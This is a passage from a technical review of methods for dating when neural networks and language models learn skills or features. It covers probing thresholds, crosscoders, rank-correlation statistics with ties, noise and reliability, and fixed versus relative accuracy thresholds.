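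The number of labels used to train the probe also affects the measured learning time. When Zhang and Bowman cut the labelled data to 1 per cent, part-of-speech accuracy fell by only 2 points for the best trained network but by considerably more for the untrained one. Suppose a network counts as knowing parts of speech when accuracy is within 4 points of the best full-data result. The untrained network meets this threshold with all the labels, so the learning time is step 0. With 1 per cent of the labels, the untrained network falls short but the best trained network still meets the threshold, so the learning time is somewhere during training. Researchers therefore need to use the same number of labels at every checkpoint, and the result applies only to that number.

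Using the same accuracy level for different tasks is also a problem, because chance accuracy varies between tasks. An accuracy of 80 per cent is 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfection when choosing between singular and plural, but about 80 per cent of the way when choosing among 45 equally common tags. Chance can also be a poor baseline. In Zhang and Bowman's data, simply giving each word its most common supertag, without using a network, was right 71.6 per cent of the time.

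*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) gives an example of how using the same threshold score for different properties can mislead. It probed eight language models for two properties of geometric problems, scoring the probes from 0 to 1. The trained models had similar scores, at 0.68 to 0.72 for the first property and 0.72 to 0.74 for the second. But training had raised the first property's scores by 0.17 to 0.22 and the second's by only 0.04 to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.65 for both, the second property would count as learned before training began, and the first only at some point during training.

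### Information that the model does not use

The gap that He and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B, between what a probe could read and which verbs the model chose, comes from the way a language model turns activations into answers. The last step multiplies the final activations h by a list of weights for each token. They call the full set of these lists the readout. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model prefers "are" to "is" if

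h · (w_are − w_is) > 0,

where w_are and w_is are the two tokens' weights. A probe can use any direction in the activations that separates singular from plural, but the model's choice depends only on this one difference.

He and colleagues also applied readouts from other intermediate checkpoints to the activations of Pythia-6.9B at step 512, and even the best did no better than chance. But the readout does lag in other respects. In Pythia-1B, the readout from step 1,000 predicted ordinary text from the activations at step 256 about 2.2 bits per token better than the model's own readout at step 256.

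He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The task was to predict how common the next word would be. The models' answers caught up with the probe by step 1,024 when the readout learned at normal or four times normal speed, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of normal speed. The final losses were almost the same. This is fairly direct evidence that a learning time based on outputs can depend on a setting that barely affects the finished model. However, they trained each version only once, and the models had just 31 million weights.

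A probe can find information in a network billions of tokens before the model can report it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) altered a 32-billion-parameter model's activations at one of several locations and asked the model which one. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe could find the location 98.3 per cent of the time, but the model was right only 11.1 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. This rise shows when the model learned to report the location. The probe's accuracy is little evidence of when the model learned anything, because the experimenters put the information into the activations themselves, and a probe found it 37.2 per cent of the time even at step 0.

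A model may answer correctly without using the information a probe found. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that probe accuracy is not evidence for or against the model using that information. They instead removed a property from the activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

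*Lagged Coupling* (2026) used probes to read directions in the activations and interventions to change them, in models of six sizes at eight checkpoints each. Probes could read the directions long before changing them affected the output, and for most sizes and checkpoints changing them had no effect. This is stronger evidence of a gap between when information appears and when the model uses it than comparing probe accuracy with the model's answers alone. But it doesn't prove that the model ignored the information, because the same information might exist elsewhere in the activations.

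A network may use information in different layers from those where probes read it best. In OLMo-3 7B, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) found that probes read moral information best in the middle layers, while interventions changed the model's output most in the early ones. By the middle of training, probe accuracy was near 100 per cent in many layers, so it could no longer show further learning.

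Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, split activations into components and looked for the smallest set sufficient for a given purpose. Across seven models, preserving predictions took substantially fewer components than reconstructing the activations. Much of the information a probe could find may therefore have little effect on the model's next-token predictions.

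### Tracking features without choosing the skill first

A probe can date only a property for which researchers have labels. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, instead let an algorithm find the features. They used a crosscoder, which describes the activations at all checkpoints with one shared dictionary. For an input x at checkpoint θ, it approximates the activations as

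activations ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ(θ) + b(θ).

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i responds to the input, dᵢ(θ) is the feature's direction at a given checkpoint, and b(θ) is a constant. The response fᵢ(x) is largely shared across checkpoints. Training the crosscoder shrinks dᵢ(θ) almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature adds nothing useful. Ge and colleagues therefore used the length of dᵢ(θ) to measure the feature's strength, and counted the feature as present at checkpoints where the length was above 0.3.

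They applied this to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that detect repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. The choice of 0.3 must affect the dates for the gradual ones.

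To check the measure, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to predict when each feature was active. The probes' loss had an average correlation of -0.867 with the feature's length, so the two methods largely agree about when a feature is present. In separate tests on Pythia-160M, removing a few dozen important features disrupted the model's performance on tasks such as choosing the right verb, so the model uses at least some of these features.

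Around step 1,000, the directions of most features changed so much that they were almost at right angles to the earlier ones. A probe trained on one side of that point would probably fail on the other, so each checkpoint needs its own probe. The timing is approximate because Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

Ge and colleagues also report that most features, once formed, last for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000 of 143,000, this differs from 60 per cent of training. A feature that never disappears is present at 66 per cent of the checkpoints if it forms at step 1,000, but at no more than 38 per cent if it forms at step 14,000.

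Other researchers date features by their effect on a task. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) fits crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time and compares how much each feature contributes to the model's performance at each checkpoint. One feature, which detects the word ending "-ans", had 53 per cent of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 33 per cent at 4 billion and 15 per cent at 286 billion. Features continued to change from detectors of particular tokens to more general grammatical detectors after accuracy had levelled off.

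The choice of checkpoints can affect which features seem to exist. He and colleagues fitted a similar dictionary to the readout weights of Pythia-1B, and 24 per cent of the dictionary's features appeared early and then faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 per cent.

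## Rank correlation and other measures of agreement between learning orders

Whatever the criterion, measuring a training run gives a list of learning times. To check whether two runs learned things in the same order, researchers usually convert the times to ranks and compute a rank correlation. The correlation can be misleadingly high because both models failed at the same tasks, and noise in each run can lower it even when the runs follow the same underlying order.

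### Rho, tau-b and W

Suppose two runs learn four skills at these invented training steps:

| Skill | Run 1 | Run 2 | Rank in run 1 | Rank in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Verb agreement | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Capital cities | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Sums | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 2 |

In run 2, verb agreement and capital cities tie for third and fourth place, so each gets the average rank of 3.5.

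Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. If item i has rank rᵢ in one run and sᵢ in the other, and r̄ and s̄ are the average ranks, then

rho = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²).

For the four skills, rho is 0.32. Many textbooks give a shortcut, 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n³ − n), where dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties, and here it gives 0.35. The error grows with the number of ties. An astronomy paper, *Large-scale correlations between QSOs and IRAS galaxies*, shows that when every item in one list is tied, the shortcut gives 0.5 whatever the order of the other list. The learning order of a model that had learned nothing would then seem to agree moderately with that of every other model. The full formula is undefined in this case because its denominator is zero.

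Kendall's tau-b compares items two at a time. SciPy, a widely used software library for scientific computing, defines it as

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)),

where P is the number of pairs in the same order in both runs, Q the number in opposite orders, T the number tied only in the first run and U the number tied only in the second. The formula leaves out pairs that are tied in both. The four skills form six pairs, of which three are in the same order, two are in opposite orders and one is tied only in run 2, so tau-b is 1/√(5 × 6), or 0.18. Without ties, tau has a simple meaning. A value of 0.6 means that 80 per cent of pairs are in the same order and 20 per cent are reversed.

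Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of runs. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the version that corrects for ties. For p runs and n items, let Rᵢ be the sum of item i's ranks over all the runs, and S the sum of the squared differences between each Rᵢ and their average. Then

W = 12S / (p²(n³ − n) − pT),

where T adds up t³ − t for every group of t tied items in every run. W is 1 when all the runs have the same order. It is also a simple function of r̄, now meaning the average rho over all pairs of runs:

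W = ((p − 1)r̄ + 1) / p.

The value of W that indicates no agreement depends on the number of runs. If the average rho is zero, W is 0.5 for two runs and 0.1 for ten. With ten runs, a W of 0.5 corresponds to an average rho of 0.44. The average rho is therefore easier to compare between studies with different numbers of runs.

### What a tie means

A tie can mean that two items really are equal or that nobody knows which came first. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) notes that statisticians have traditionally assumed the order is unknown. That assumption suits learning times, since most ties arise when a model learns two items between the same two checkpoints.

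Tau has two common versions for rankings with ties. Tau-a divides P − Q by the number of all pairs, which gives the average tau we would get by breaking the ties at random. It is 0.17 for the four skills. Corsi and Urbano explain that tau-a is for measuring how accurately one ranking reproduces a reference ranking. Tau-b is for comparing two rankings when neither is the reference, and it corrects for the information lost in the ties.

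Breaking ties by a fixed rule is riskier. When Corsi and Urbano compared search-engine results and ordered tied documents by ID number, the similarity scores went up because tied documents appeared in the same order in both lists. The same can happen with learning times if a program sorts skills by learning time and leaves tied ones in alphabetical order.

*Weighting by Tying* (2023) suggests another approach to ties of unknown order, which is to consider every value the correlation could take. Rho for the four skills is 0.4 if run 2 learned verb agreement just before capital cities, and 0.2 if it learned them in the opposite order. When there are only a few ties, this range shows whether more closely spaced checkpoints could change the conclusion.

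### Tasks that neither model learns

Items that a model never learns usually make up the largest group of ties. Suppose two models learn five of ten tasks in exactly opposite orders and never learn the other five, which tie for last place.

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F to J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in model 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 each |
| Rank in model 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 each |

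Rho is 0.72, tau-b is 0.43 and W is 0.86, even though the two models learned their tasks in opposite orders. The ten pairs of learned tasks are all reversed, but the 25 pairs of one learned and one never-learned task are all in the same order in both models. The ten pairs of never-learned tasks are tied in both models, so tau-b excludes them and equals (25 − 10)/35.

If the models had learned the five tasks in unrelated orders, rho would have averaged 0.86 and tau-b 0.71. Even a few never-learned tasks raise rho substantially. With eight tasks learned in unrelated orders and two never learned, rho averages 0.49.

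The high values do reflect something real, because the models agree about which tasks are hard. But this is a different claim from saying that they learn tasks in the same order. Medical statisticians have a similar problem with pairs of event times, such as the times at which disease affects a patient's two eyes, when some eyes are never affected. Hino, Kato and Emura (2026), in *A bivariate cure copula model with zero-inflated gamma frailty for right-censored data*, use separate parameters for whether the event ever happens and for when it happens. For the first they use an odds ratio. Applied to learning, it would be

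odds ratio = (learned by both × learned by neither) / (learned only by model 1 × learned only by model 2).

An odds ratio of 1 means that whether one model learned a task doesn't help predict whether the other did. For the ten tasks, the odds ratio is infinite because both models learned the same ones.

A simple way to apply the same idea is to count the items learned by both models, by only one and by neither, and then recompute the rank correlation on the items both learned. In the example, this gives −1 for both rho and tau-b.

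Comparing only the items that both models learned leaves fewer items, which makes the correlation less certain, and narrows the range of difficulty, which tends to lower it. Suppose learning times in two models are roughly bell-shaped with a correlation of 0.8, and training stops when each model has learned half of the items. Both models have then learned about 40 per cent of the items, and the correlation among those is only about 0.60. A drop after selection is therefore not enough to show that the original correlation was misleading.

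Comparing only the tasks that both models learned can also remove the strongest disagreements. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, model 1 learns A to F in alphabetical order, while model 2 learns B to F in the same order but never learns A. Neither model learns the other four. Rho is 1 for the five shared tasks, which exclude A, but 0.63 for all ten when each model's unlearned tasks are tied for last. Reporting the task counts and both correlations makes such cases visible.

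Rank-biased overlap, the measure that Corsi and Urbano extended to handle ties, gives most weight to the items at the top of each list. For every depth d, it calculates the share of the first d items that the two lists have in common, then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9 and a cutoff at the fifth place, the two models that learned five tasks in opposite orders score 0.36. Identical orders would score 1, and unrelated orders of those five tasks would average 0.56. This measure suits questions about what models learn first, and it can compare lists that share only some items.

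### Agreement scores that need no learning time

Hacohen and colleagues compared networks without first choosing when each had learned an example. They trained N networks of the same design and, at each epoch, calculated two scores for every example:

- True-positive agreement is the share of the networks that give the right label.
- Agreement is the share that give the most common answer, right or wrong.

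If three of ten networks label a photograph "frog", six label it "cat" and one labels it "deer", the agreement is 0.6. The true-positive agreement is 0.3 if the photograph shows a frog and 0.6 if it shows a cat. An example's accessibility score is its true-positive agreement averaged over the epochs. For a single network, this score is the fraction of checkpoints at which the network labels the example correctly.

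The main experiment used 27 ResNet-50, 22 AlexNet and 6 DenseNet networks, all trained on ImageNet. If the networks of one design had learned the photographs independently, each photograph's true-positive agreement would have been close to the networks' average accuracy. Hacohen and colleagues simulated this with random right and wrong answers matched to the real networks' accuracy, and the scores formed a single hump. The real networks' scores instead gathered near 0 and 1. After a few epochs, all the networks got a small group of photographs right and nearly all the others wrong. As training continued, photographs moved from the group near 0 to the group near 1.

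The accessibility scores from two separate sets of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet. On smaller datasets, correlations between different architectures ranged from 0.78 to 0.83. Networks trained on separate parts of the Fashion MNIST training set also learned the test images in almost the same order, so the shared order does not depend on the particular images used for training.

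The pattern also appeared in a simpler network. When Hacohen and colleagues removed the non-linear steps from a small image network, the photographs split even more sharply into those that all 100 copies got right and those that all got wrong. But the pattern largely disappeared when they trained 100 copies of the original network on artificial images of striped patches. These networks reached similar accuracy but apparently learned the images in different orders.

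Photographs that almost no network of either design ever gets right have accessibility scores near 0 in both collections, which raises the correlation just as tasks F to J did above. AlexNet finished with an error rate of 45 per cent, so it failed to learn many photographs. The correlation of 0.87 therefore combines agreement about which photographs were learnable with agreement about their order.

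### The floor set by accuracy

Accurate networks must agree to some extent, because they make few errors to differ on. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) calculated how much in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*. Their measure, which is stricter than that of Hacohen and colleagues, is the number of photographs that all the networks get right at a given epoch, divided by the number that at least one gets right.

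If five networks are each right on 90 per cent of photographs, each is wrong on 10 per cent. Even if no two networks ever miss the same photograph, their errors cover only half of the photographs, so all five must be right on the other half. In general, the floor is

lowest possible agreement = 1 − (sum of the networks' error rates), or 0 if the sum is more than 1.

Real networks are unlikely to spread their errors so evenly. If the errors were independent, all five would be right on 59 per cent of the photographs (0.9⁵). The table gives both figures, as shares of all photographs, for five equally accurate networks.

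| Accuracy of each network | Lowest possible share that all five get right | Share if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% |

If five networks are each 90 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, all five will be correct on about 59 per cent of examples. Agreement of 60 per cent, measured this way, is therefore no evidence of a shared learning order at that accuracy, though it would be striking at 50 per cent accuracy, where independent errors would produce about 3 per cent. Agreement is most informative in the middle of training, because late in training it is high whether or not the networks learned the examples in the same order.

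Pliushch and colleagues trained five copies of DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 and found that agreement between the copies was well above the minimum possible, especially in the early epochs. Agreement was similar between four quite different architectures, and when they varied the batch size. It was also higher than it would be if the networks made errors independently.

Pliushch and colleagues then trained networks on random labels and still found agreement, though it grew more slowly. This contradicts Hacohen and colleagues, who had found no shared order with random labels. Hacohen and colleagues used 100 small networks and 2,500 photographs of small mammals, while Pliushch and colleagues used five large networks and all of CIFAR-10. Hacohen and colleagues also looked for a split between photographs that nearly all networks got right and those that nearly all got wrong. A weak shared tendency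 to learn some photographs earlier might raise the share that all five networks get right without producing such a split. Such a tendency could well exist, because some photographs will by chance share a random label with similar-looking ones, which should make them easier to learn.

Pliushch and colleagues concluded that the shared order comes mainly from the images. To find out which properties matter, they measured four kinds of visual complexity: the number of distinct regions, the total strength of edges, the variability of brightness (entropy) and the amount of fine detail. At each epoch, they averaged each measure over the images that all five networks got right, and correlated this average with the level of agreement.

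The direction of the correlations depended on the dataset. On Pascal, a collection of everyday scenes, networks agreed first on simpler images, and the correlation between agreement and average entropy was 0.88. They also agreed earlier on images with large objects. On KTH-TIPS2b, a set of close-up textures, they agreed first on the more complex images. The same was true on ImageNet, but the differences were small, and on CIFAR-10 they were negligible. No single measure of visual simplicity therefore explains the order on all four datasets.

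Even the correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is calculated across epochs, not photographs. During training, the set of photographs that all the networks get right grows towards the full training set, so its average entropy must move towards the full set's average. If the first photographs in the set have even slightly lower entropy than average, entropy and agreement will tend to rise together. The correlation could therefore be close to 1 even if a photograph's entropy barely predicted when the networks learned it. Correlating each photograph's entropy with its own learning time would be a better test.

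### How noise limits a correlation

Two runs of the same model with different seeds do not learn items in exactly the same order. The correlation between such runs is called the reliability of the learning order, and it limits how strongly the order can correlate with anything else. If the noise in each run is independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2).

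If both models have a reliability of 0.6 and their true orders are identical, the correlation between one run of each will be only about 0.6. If the observed correlation is 0.48, the true one is about 0.48/0.6, or 0.8. The formula is exact only for ordinary correlations, but it is a useful approximation for rank correlations. Without knowing the reliability, we can't tell whether an observed correlation of 0.5 means that two designs learn in different orders or that single runs are noisy.

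Averaging learning times over several runs reduces the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k runs:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one run. With r = 0.6 and five runs, it is 3/3.4, or 0.88, so two models with identical true orders would now show a correlation of about 0.88.

By the same formula, the correlation of 0.99 between two sets of 13 ResNet-50 networks corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 between single networks. That is still high, but averages over 13 networks would have a correlation of 0.93 even if single networks had one of only 0.5. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the lower correlation of 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, because single AlexNet networks would need to have a correlation of only about 0.13 with one another.

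*Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* measured this kind of noise for ten difficulty scores. Eight came from the 40 CIFAR-10 runs described earlier, each lasting 160 epochs:

- the average loss and the average accuracy over training
- the average lead of the right class over its strongest rival
- the number of forgetting events and the lasting-correct time
- two measures of error taken at epoch 20, one of them based on how strongly the example would change the weights
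- how much the network's sensitivity to each pixel varied during training.

The other two scores came from earlier work. One measured how much a group of networks disagreed about an example, and the other measured how much a trained network's output changed after further training without the example.

Most scores, though not the lasting-correct time, varied more from run to run for hard photographs than for easy ones. The ranks of easy photographs were still unreliable, because their scores were so close together that a small change could move a photograph past many others. When the experimenters compared each score's average over five runs with its average over another five, the median photograph moved by 3 to 10 per cent of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. Some moved much further, with the 95 per cent interval reaching 10 to 40 per cent of the dataset.

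Large moves like these can occur even when the correlation is high. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, two rankings of 50,000 photographs can have a correlation of 0.97 while the median difference in a photograph's position is about 2,000 places. Such a correlation supports statements about broad groups, such as the easiest tenth of the photographs, but is weak evidence of whether one photograph comes before another of similar difficulty.

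When each score was averaged over all available runs, every pair of the ten scores had a rank correlation above 0.6, and most correlations were much higher. A single combined score that weighted all ten nearly equally captured about 85 per cent of their variation. The scores therefore measure largely the same thing, and a high correlation with an old score is not enough to show that a new one is a good substitute. Combining the scores did not reduce the noise between runs, so it cannot replace extra runs.

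Averaging scores over runs usually raised the correlation between different scores, but measuring two scores in the same run could raise it too. For instance, forgetting events and lasting-correct times from one run agreed with each other better than either agreed with the other's average over 40 runs. A late error adds a forgetting event and delays the lasting-correct time, so chance errors in a run affect both scores. Taking the scores from separate runs avoids this shared effect when testing whether two criteria agree about the order in general.

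### What an average can hide

The formulas for noise assume that all runs follow one true order with random errors around it. Runs might instead fall into groups with different orders. Suppose half of the runs learn six skills in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other half in the order C, B, A, F, E, D. The average rank is 2 for A, B and C, and 5 for D, E and F. Any two collections of runs that are each split evenly between the groups have the same average ranks, so their correlation is 1. But a run from one group and a run from the other have a rho of only 0.54, and no run has the three-way ties that appear in the average.

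Averaging more runs would make this mistake more convincing, because the average would become more stable. Researchers can find such groups by correlating every pair of runs. In the example, each correlation would be either 1 or 0.54. If the runs differed only by random noise, the correlations would form a single cluster.

W can hide disagreement in the same way. In an example with four species of mite, Legendre ranked ten sites by the abundance of each species, so each species corresponds to a run. W was 0.44 and statistically significant (p = 0.045). But the correlations between pairs of species ranged from −0.42 to 0.84, and the ranking for one species showed no sign of agreement with the other three.

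A significant Kendall's W shows only that at least some training runs agree on the order of learning. To find any run that learned in an unusual order, researchers could use a test that Legendre applied to species. The test shuffles one species' ranks and leaves the others unchanged. If the species agrees with the others, shuffling usually lowers W. For one species that disagreed with the others, 71 per cent of the shuffles gave a W at least as high as the original.

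### What to compare a correlation with

Papers often report a correlation with a p-value, which is the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong if the two orders were unrelated. SciPy's documentation warns that a small p-value is not evidence of a large effect. With enough items, almost any correlation is statistically significant. Hacohen and colleagues reported a p-value below 10^(−50) for a correlation of 0.99, but with about 1.28 million items, the number of training photographs in ImageNet, a correlation of just 0.014 would also give a p-value below 10^(−50). Even their correlation of 0.05 between AdaBoost and the networks had a p-value below 10^(−20).

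These p-values also assume that the items are independent. Near-identical photographs, or questions about the same fact, tend to be learned together, so a dataset that contains them provides less evidence than the same number of independent items would.

For studies of a few tasks or skills, the more common problem is that the estimated correlation is uncertain. With a rho of 0.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about −0.11 to 0.90 for ten items and about 0.43 to 0.73 for 91, the number of skills that Liu, Sun and colleagues timed. Ties make the usual formulas for small samples less accurate. In an example with seven pairs of measurements and some ties, SciPy's standard approximation gives a p-value of 0.09, while the exact calculation over all possible pairings gives 0.12.

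Even an accurate p-value only measures evidence against the hypothesis that the two learning orders are unrelated. That hypothesis is hardly ever true of two language models, because short common words are easier for both to learn than rare technical terms. A more useful test compares the observed correlation with the one we would expect if the orders were related only through a known feature, such as word frequency.

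One such test keeps the never-learned items in last place and shuffles only the learning times of the items that both models learned. For the ten tasks above, the average rho after shuffling is 0.86, and only one of the 120 possible orders gives a value as low as the observed 0.72. The usual test would count 0.72 as evidence of a shared order, even though this test shows that the models disagree on the order of the tasks they both learned. Researchers can similarly test for a shared order beyond the effect of data frequency by shuffling only among items of similar frequency.

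To test whether two designs learn in different orders, we need to compare the agreement between them with the agreement between repeated runs of the same design. If a ResNet and a VGG network agree as closely as two ResNets with different seeds, there is no evidence of a difference. If they agree less closely, and both designs are about equally consistent across runs, they probably learn in different orders, even if the correlation between them is high.

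*Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* compared the scores of individual photographs across network designs, using 20 runs of each variant of ResNet and VGG. For each photograph, it tested whether the average score differed between two designs by more than the variation between runs would explain. Many photographs had scores that did, and only a minority had scores that did not depend on the design.

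They then selected the eight photographs that differed most and used their scores to predict whether a network was a ResNet-20 or a VGG-16. For most types of score, the predictions were right for every network set aside for testing. Predictions from the eight photographs that differed least were no better than chance.

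## Fixed and relative thresholds for skills

The choice of threshold can determine whether two models seem to learn skills in the same order. Liu and colleagues measured when language models learned each of 91 skills. The mean rank correlation between models was 0.86 when "learned" meant reaching the same accuracy in every model, but 0.50 under another rule applied to the same training runs and tests. They conclude that models share a learning order only under the first rule.

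### Four rules for the same trajectories

The study covers nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: three from the Pythia family, three from OLMo-2, one from OLMo-3, and LLM360's Amber and Crystal. Their developers used different training data. Liu and colleagues tested each model at about 20 checkpoints within the first 1 trillion tokens of training. The Pythia runs end at 300 billion tokens.

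Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's currency. The other 38 are composites, which chain simple tasks together, such as translating "hola" into English and writing the result backwards ("olleh"). An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

Fixed and relative thresholds work as they did for surprisal, except that accuracy has to rise to the threshold. A fixed threshold is a set accuracy, such as 50 per cent, and a relative threshold is a set share of the model's own best score on the task. The table gives rho for pairs of models under four rules.

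| Rule | Mean rho | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| Fixed, 80%, held for three checkpoints | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| Relative, 50% of the model's best | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| Relative, 80% of the model's best | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which compares nine models, or 36 pairs. In the main text, the mean for a fixed threshold of 80 per cent is 0.81 over 45 pairs. The main text has more pairs because its table includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which is missing from the paper's list of models. Excluding that model barely changes the mean, which becomes 0.82.

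The task counts are harder to reconcile. The main text gives 91 tasks, but the correlations in the appendix use between 93 and 107 per pair. The appendix's plots seem to include curves for both groups of tasks and their members, such as one for logical operations and one for each operation. If the correlations also include both, they count some skills twice.

### A share of a low peak

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the rules to how a relative threshold treats weak models. Suppose a strong model's accuracy on a task peaks at 0.9 and a weak model's at 0.2. A threshold of half the peak is then 0.45 for the strong model and 0.10 for the weak one. The weak model may pass 0.10 early by getting a few easy questions right, so it can seem to learn the task first, even though it fails four out of five questions at its best. In their view, a fixed threshold marks when a model can actually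 do a task, and models share the order in which they reach that point on different tasks.

The problem is worst for tasks that a model hardly learns. If a model's best score on a task is 2 per cent, one or two stray correct answers determine when a relative threshold counts the task as learned. If the best score is zero, the rule taken literally counts the task as learned at the first checkpoint, because half of zero is zero. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped the 12 of 38 composites whose accuracy barely changed during training, most of which stayed at zero. These 12 seem to be the ones that require writing a word backwards.

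The results for individual pairs only partly support this explanation. As expected, the lowest correlations under the 50 per cent relative rule are between the largest model, OLMo-2 13B, and two smaller ones, Pythia-1.4B (0.085) and Pythia-410M (0.129). But switching from a fixed threshold of 50 per cent to the relative rule lowers the mean correlation only slightly among the three Pythia models, from 0.88 to 0.81, and much more among the three OLMo-2 models, from 0.86 to 0.53. A difference in strength does not obviously explain this, because the largest Pythia model has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with only 13 times for the OLMo-2 models.

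Two other features of the relative rule may contribute. The first is that the required level depends on the length of training, as it did for surprisal. This could help explain why the Pythia models, whose runs are shorter, differ from the rest, but it can't fully explain the difference. Amber's record extends to 1,000 billion tokens, yet its order is closer to those of the Pythia models (0.70 to 0.76) than to that of OLMo-2 13B (0.28).

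The second is that the best score is a single measurement, so one checkpoint that scores high by chance raises the threshold for the entire run. Liu and colleagues note that OLMo-2 13B's trajectories are less stable than most, which would make its relative learning times less reliable.

### What a fixed threshold adds

A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness, because it mixes how fast a model learns a task with how good it eventually gets. In an invented example, a model improves on three tasks at the same pace, and accuracy on each is halfway to its final level at 100 billion tokens. The tasks differ only in that final level.

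| Final accuracy | Reaches half of its final level | Reaches 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 billion tokens | 112 billion |
| 0.60 | 100 billion tokens | 224 billion |
| 0.45 | 100 billion tokens | never |

The fixed threshold ranks the tasks clearly, but by their final accuracy. Two models that end up good and bad at the same tasks will therefore tend to get similar rankings, even if they improved on the tasks in different orders.

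Tasks that neither model learns also raise the agreement, because they tie for last place in both orders, as in the ten-task example above. If two models never learn the same 12 of 91 tasks and learn the other 79 in unrelated orders, rho averages 0.34. With 40 shared never-learned tasks, it averages 0.81. An overall rho of 0.86 would mean a correlation of 0.79 among the learned tasks in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Because of the 12 backwards-writing composites, 12 is a reasonable minimum number of shared never-learned tasks for most pairs. Pairs that include a small model probably share more.

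The two explanations predict different results on tasks that both models eventually do well. If both models finish above 80 per cent on a task, half of each model's best score lies between 0.40 and 0.50, so the fixed and relative rules nearly coincide and final accuracy hardly varies. One could recompute the correlation for each pair of models on those tasks alone. If it stayed close to 0.8, the models would share an order of learning even among tasks they both do well. If it fell much further than the smaller spread of difficulty would explain, most of the original agreement would have come from final accuracy and shared failures. Liu and colleagues have released their data and code, so this comparison needs no new training, but nobody seems to have published it.

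Until someone does, the figure of 0.86 is strong evidence that models agree about which skills are hard, and weaker evidence that they learn the achievable ones in the same order. The low figures for relative thresholds do not rule out a shared order, because they include learning times for tasks that a model never came close to mastering.

### Tests with ten questions

Both kinds of threshold rely on the measured accuracy being close to the true accuracy. Many of the composite tasks have more than 150 questions, but 18 of the simple tasks have between 5 and 20. Basic arithmetic has 10 questions, each logical operation has 12, and finding a stated value in irrelevant text has 5.

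On a short test, a model can reach 50 per cent by luck. The table shows how often this would happen to a model whose true accuracy is 30 per cent.

| Questions | Reaches 50% on one test | Reaches 50% on at least one of ten independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 175 | under 0.000001 | under 0.00001 |

It also matters whether accuracy must reach 50 per cent or exceed it, and the paper describes the threshold both ways. On ten questions, exceeding 50 per cent takes six correct answers instead of five, which lowers the two probabilities from 0.15 and 0.80 to 0.05 and 0.38.

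The last column overstates the risk because it assumes the ten tests are independent. A real model answers the same ten questions at every checkpoint and tends to repeat its answers. If its answers never changed, the probability of passing at least once would stay at 0.15. The true value lies between 0.15 and 0.80.

Reusing the same questions causes a different error, which more checkpoints cannot reduce. If a test's ten sums happen to be easier than arithmetic in general, every model that takes it will seem to learn arithmetic too early, whatever the threshold. This shared error raises the correlation between the models' learning orders, whereas chance variation in their answers lowers it. To remove the shared error, one could split each task's questions at random, time one model on the first half and the other on the second, and correlate the two orders. A task with five questions would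 leave only two or three for each model, too few to measure much.

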